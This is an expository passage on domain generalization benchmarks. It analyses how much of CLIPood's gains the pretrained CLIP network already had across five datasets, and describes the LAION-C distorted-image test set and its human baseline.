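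Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, provide the numbers to calculate how much of a method's score the pretrained network already had before the method was applied. They tested a CLIP-type network without further training (zero-shot), after ordinary ERM training, and after training with CLIPood, a method that keeps the network close to its pretrained state. They also trained an oracle, whose training data included images from the test domain. The next table gives the share of the gap between ERM and the oracle that the zero-shot network and CLIPood each recover.

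| Dataset | ERM | Zero-shot | CLIPood | Oracle | Zero-shot share | CLIPood share | CLIPood share, poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 75.0 | 85.4 | 88.3 | 86.2 | 0.93 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| PACS | 85.2 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| DomainNet | 50.5 | 59.5 | 63.6 | 70.4 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| VLCS | 77.9 | 82.4 | 83.4 | 87.9 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
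| Terra Incognita | 39.0 | 33.2 | 58.5 | 92.4 | −0.11 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

On PACS, CLIPood recovers 97% of the gap between ERM and the oracle, but the pretrained network recovers 98% without any fine-tuning. The gap exists mainly because ERM training made the network less accurate. On Office-Home, CLIPood beats the oracle, which probably lost some accuracy in the same way. Terra Incognita is the only dataset where CLIPood's whole gain over ERM comes from something other than the network's zero-shot accuracy, and there it remains 34 points below the oracle.

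The last column covers images that the pretrained network had not learned to associate closely with their correct labels. Teterwak and colleagues identified them by comparing the network's internal representations of each image and its label, and discarded the lowest-scoring images because many were mislabelled. CLIPood's share is lower on the remaining poorly aligned images in all five datasets. These images are generally harder, often because the object is small. But the floor and the oracle were measured on the same images, so difficulty alone does not explain the lower shares.

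One response is to build test images that are unlikely to appear on the web. *LAION-C* applies six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, it is about 70 from the web images in LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. The accuracies of nine models pretrained on LAION data had a standard deviation of about 27 points on *LAION-C*, compared with an average of about 10 on other OOD datasets. *LAION-C* therefore separates models that score almost alike on the older tests.

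*LAION-C* also has a human reference, from 19 people who classified the distorted images in a laboratory. The best models now match or beat the best participants, so a metric that uses human accuracy as its ceiling would give these models scores of about 1 or more. Such scores are a poor guide to how much a model could still improve, because the participants saw each image for only 2.5 seconds and had not trained extensively on the distortions. Testing on strange images also has a drawback, because a user who works with sketches or foggy photographs may be better served by a model trained on millions of them, even if its score on such images no longer measures generalisation.
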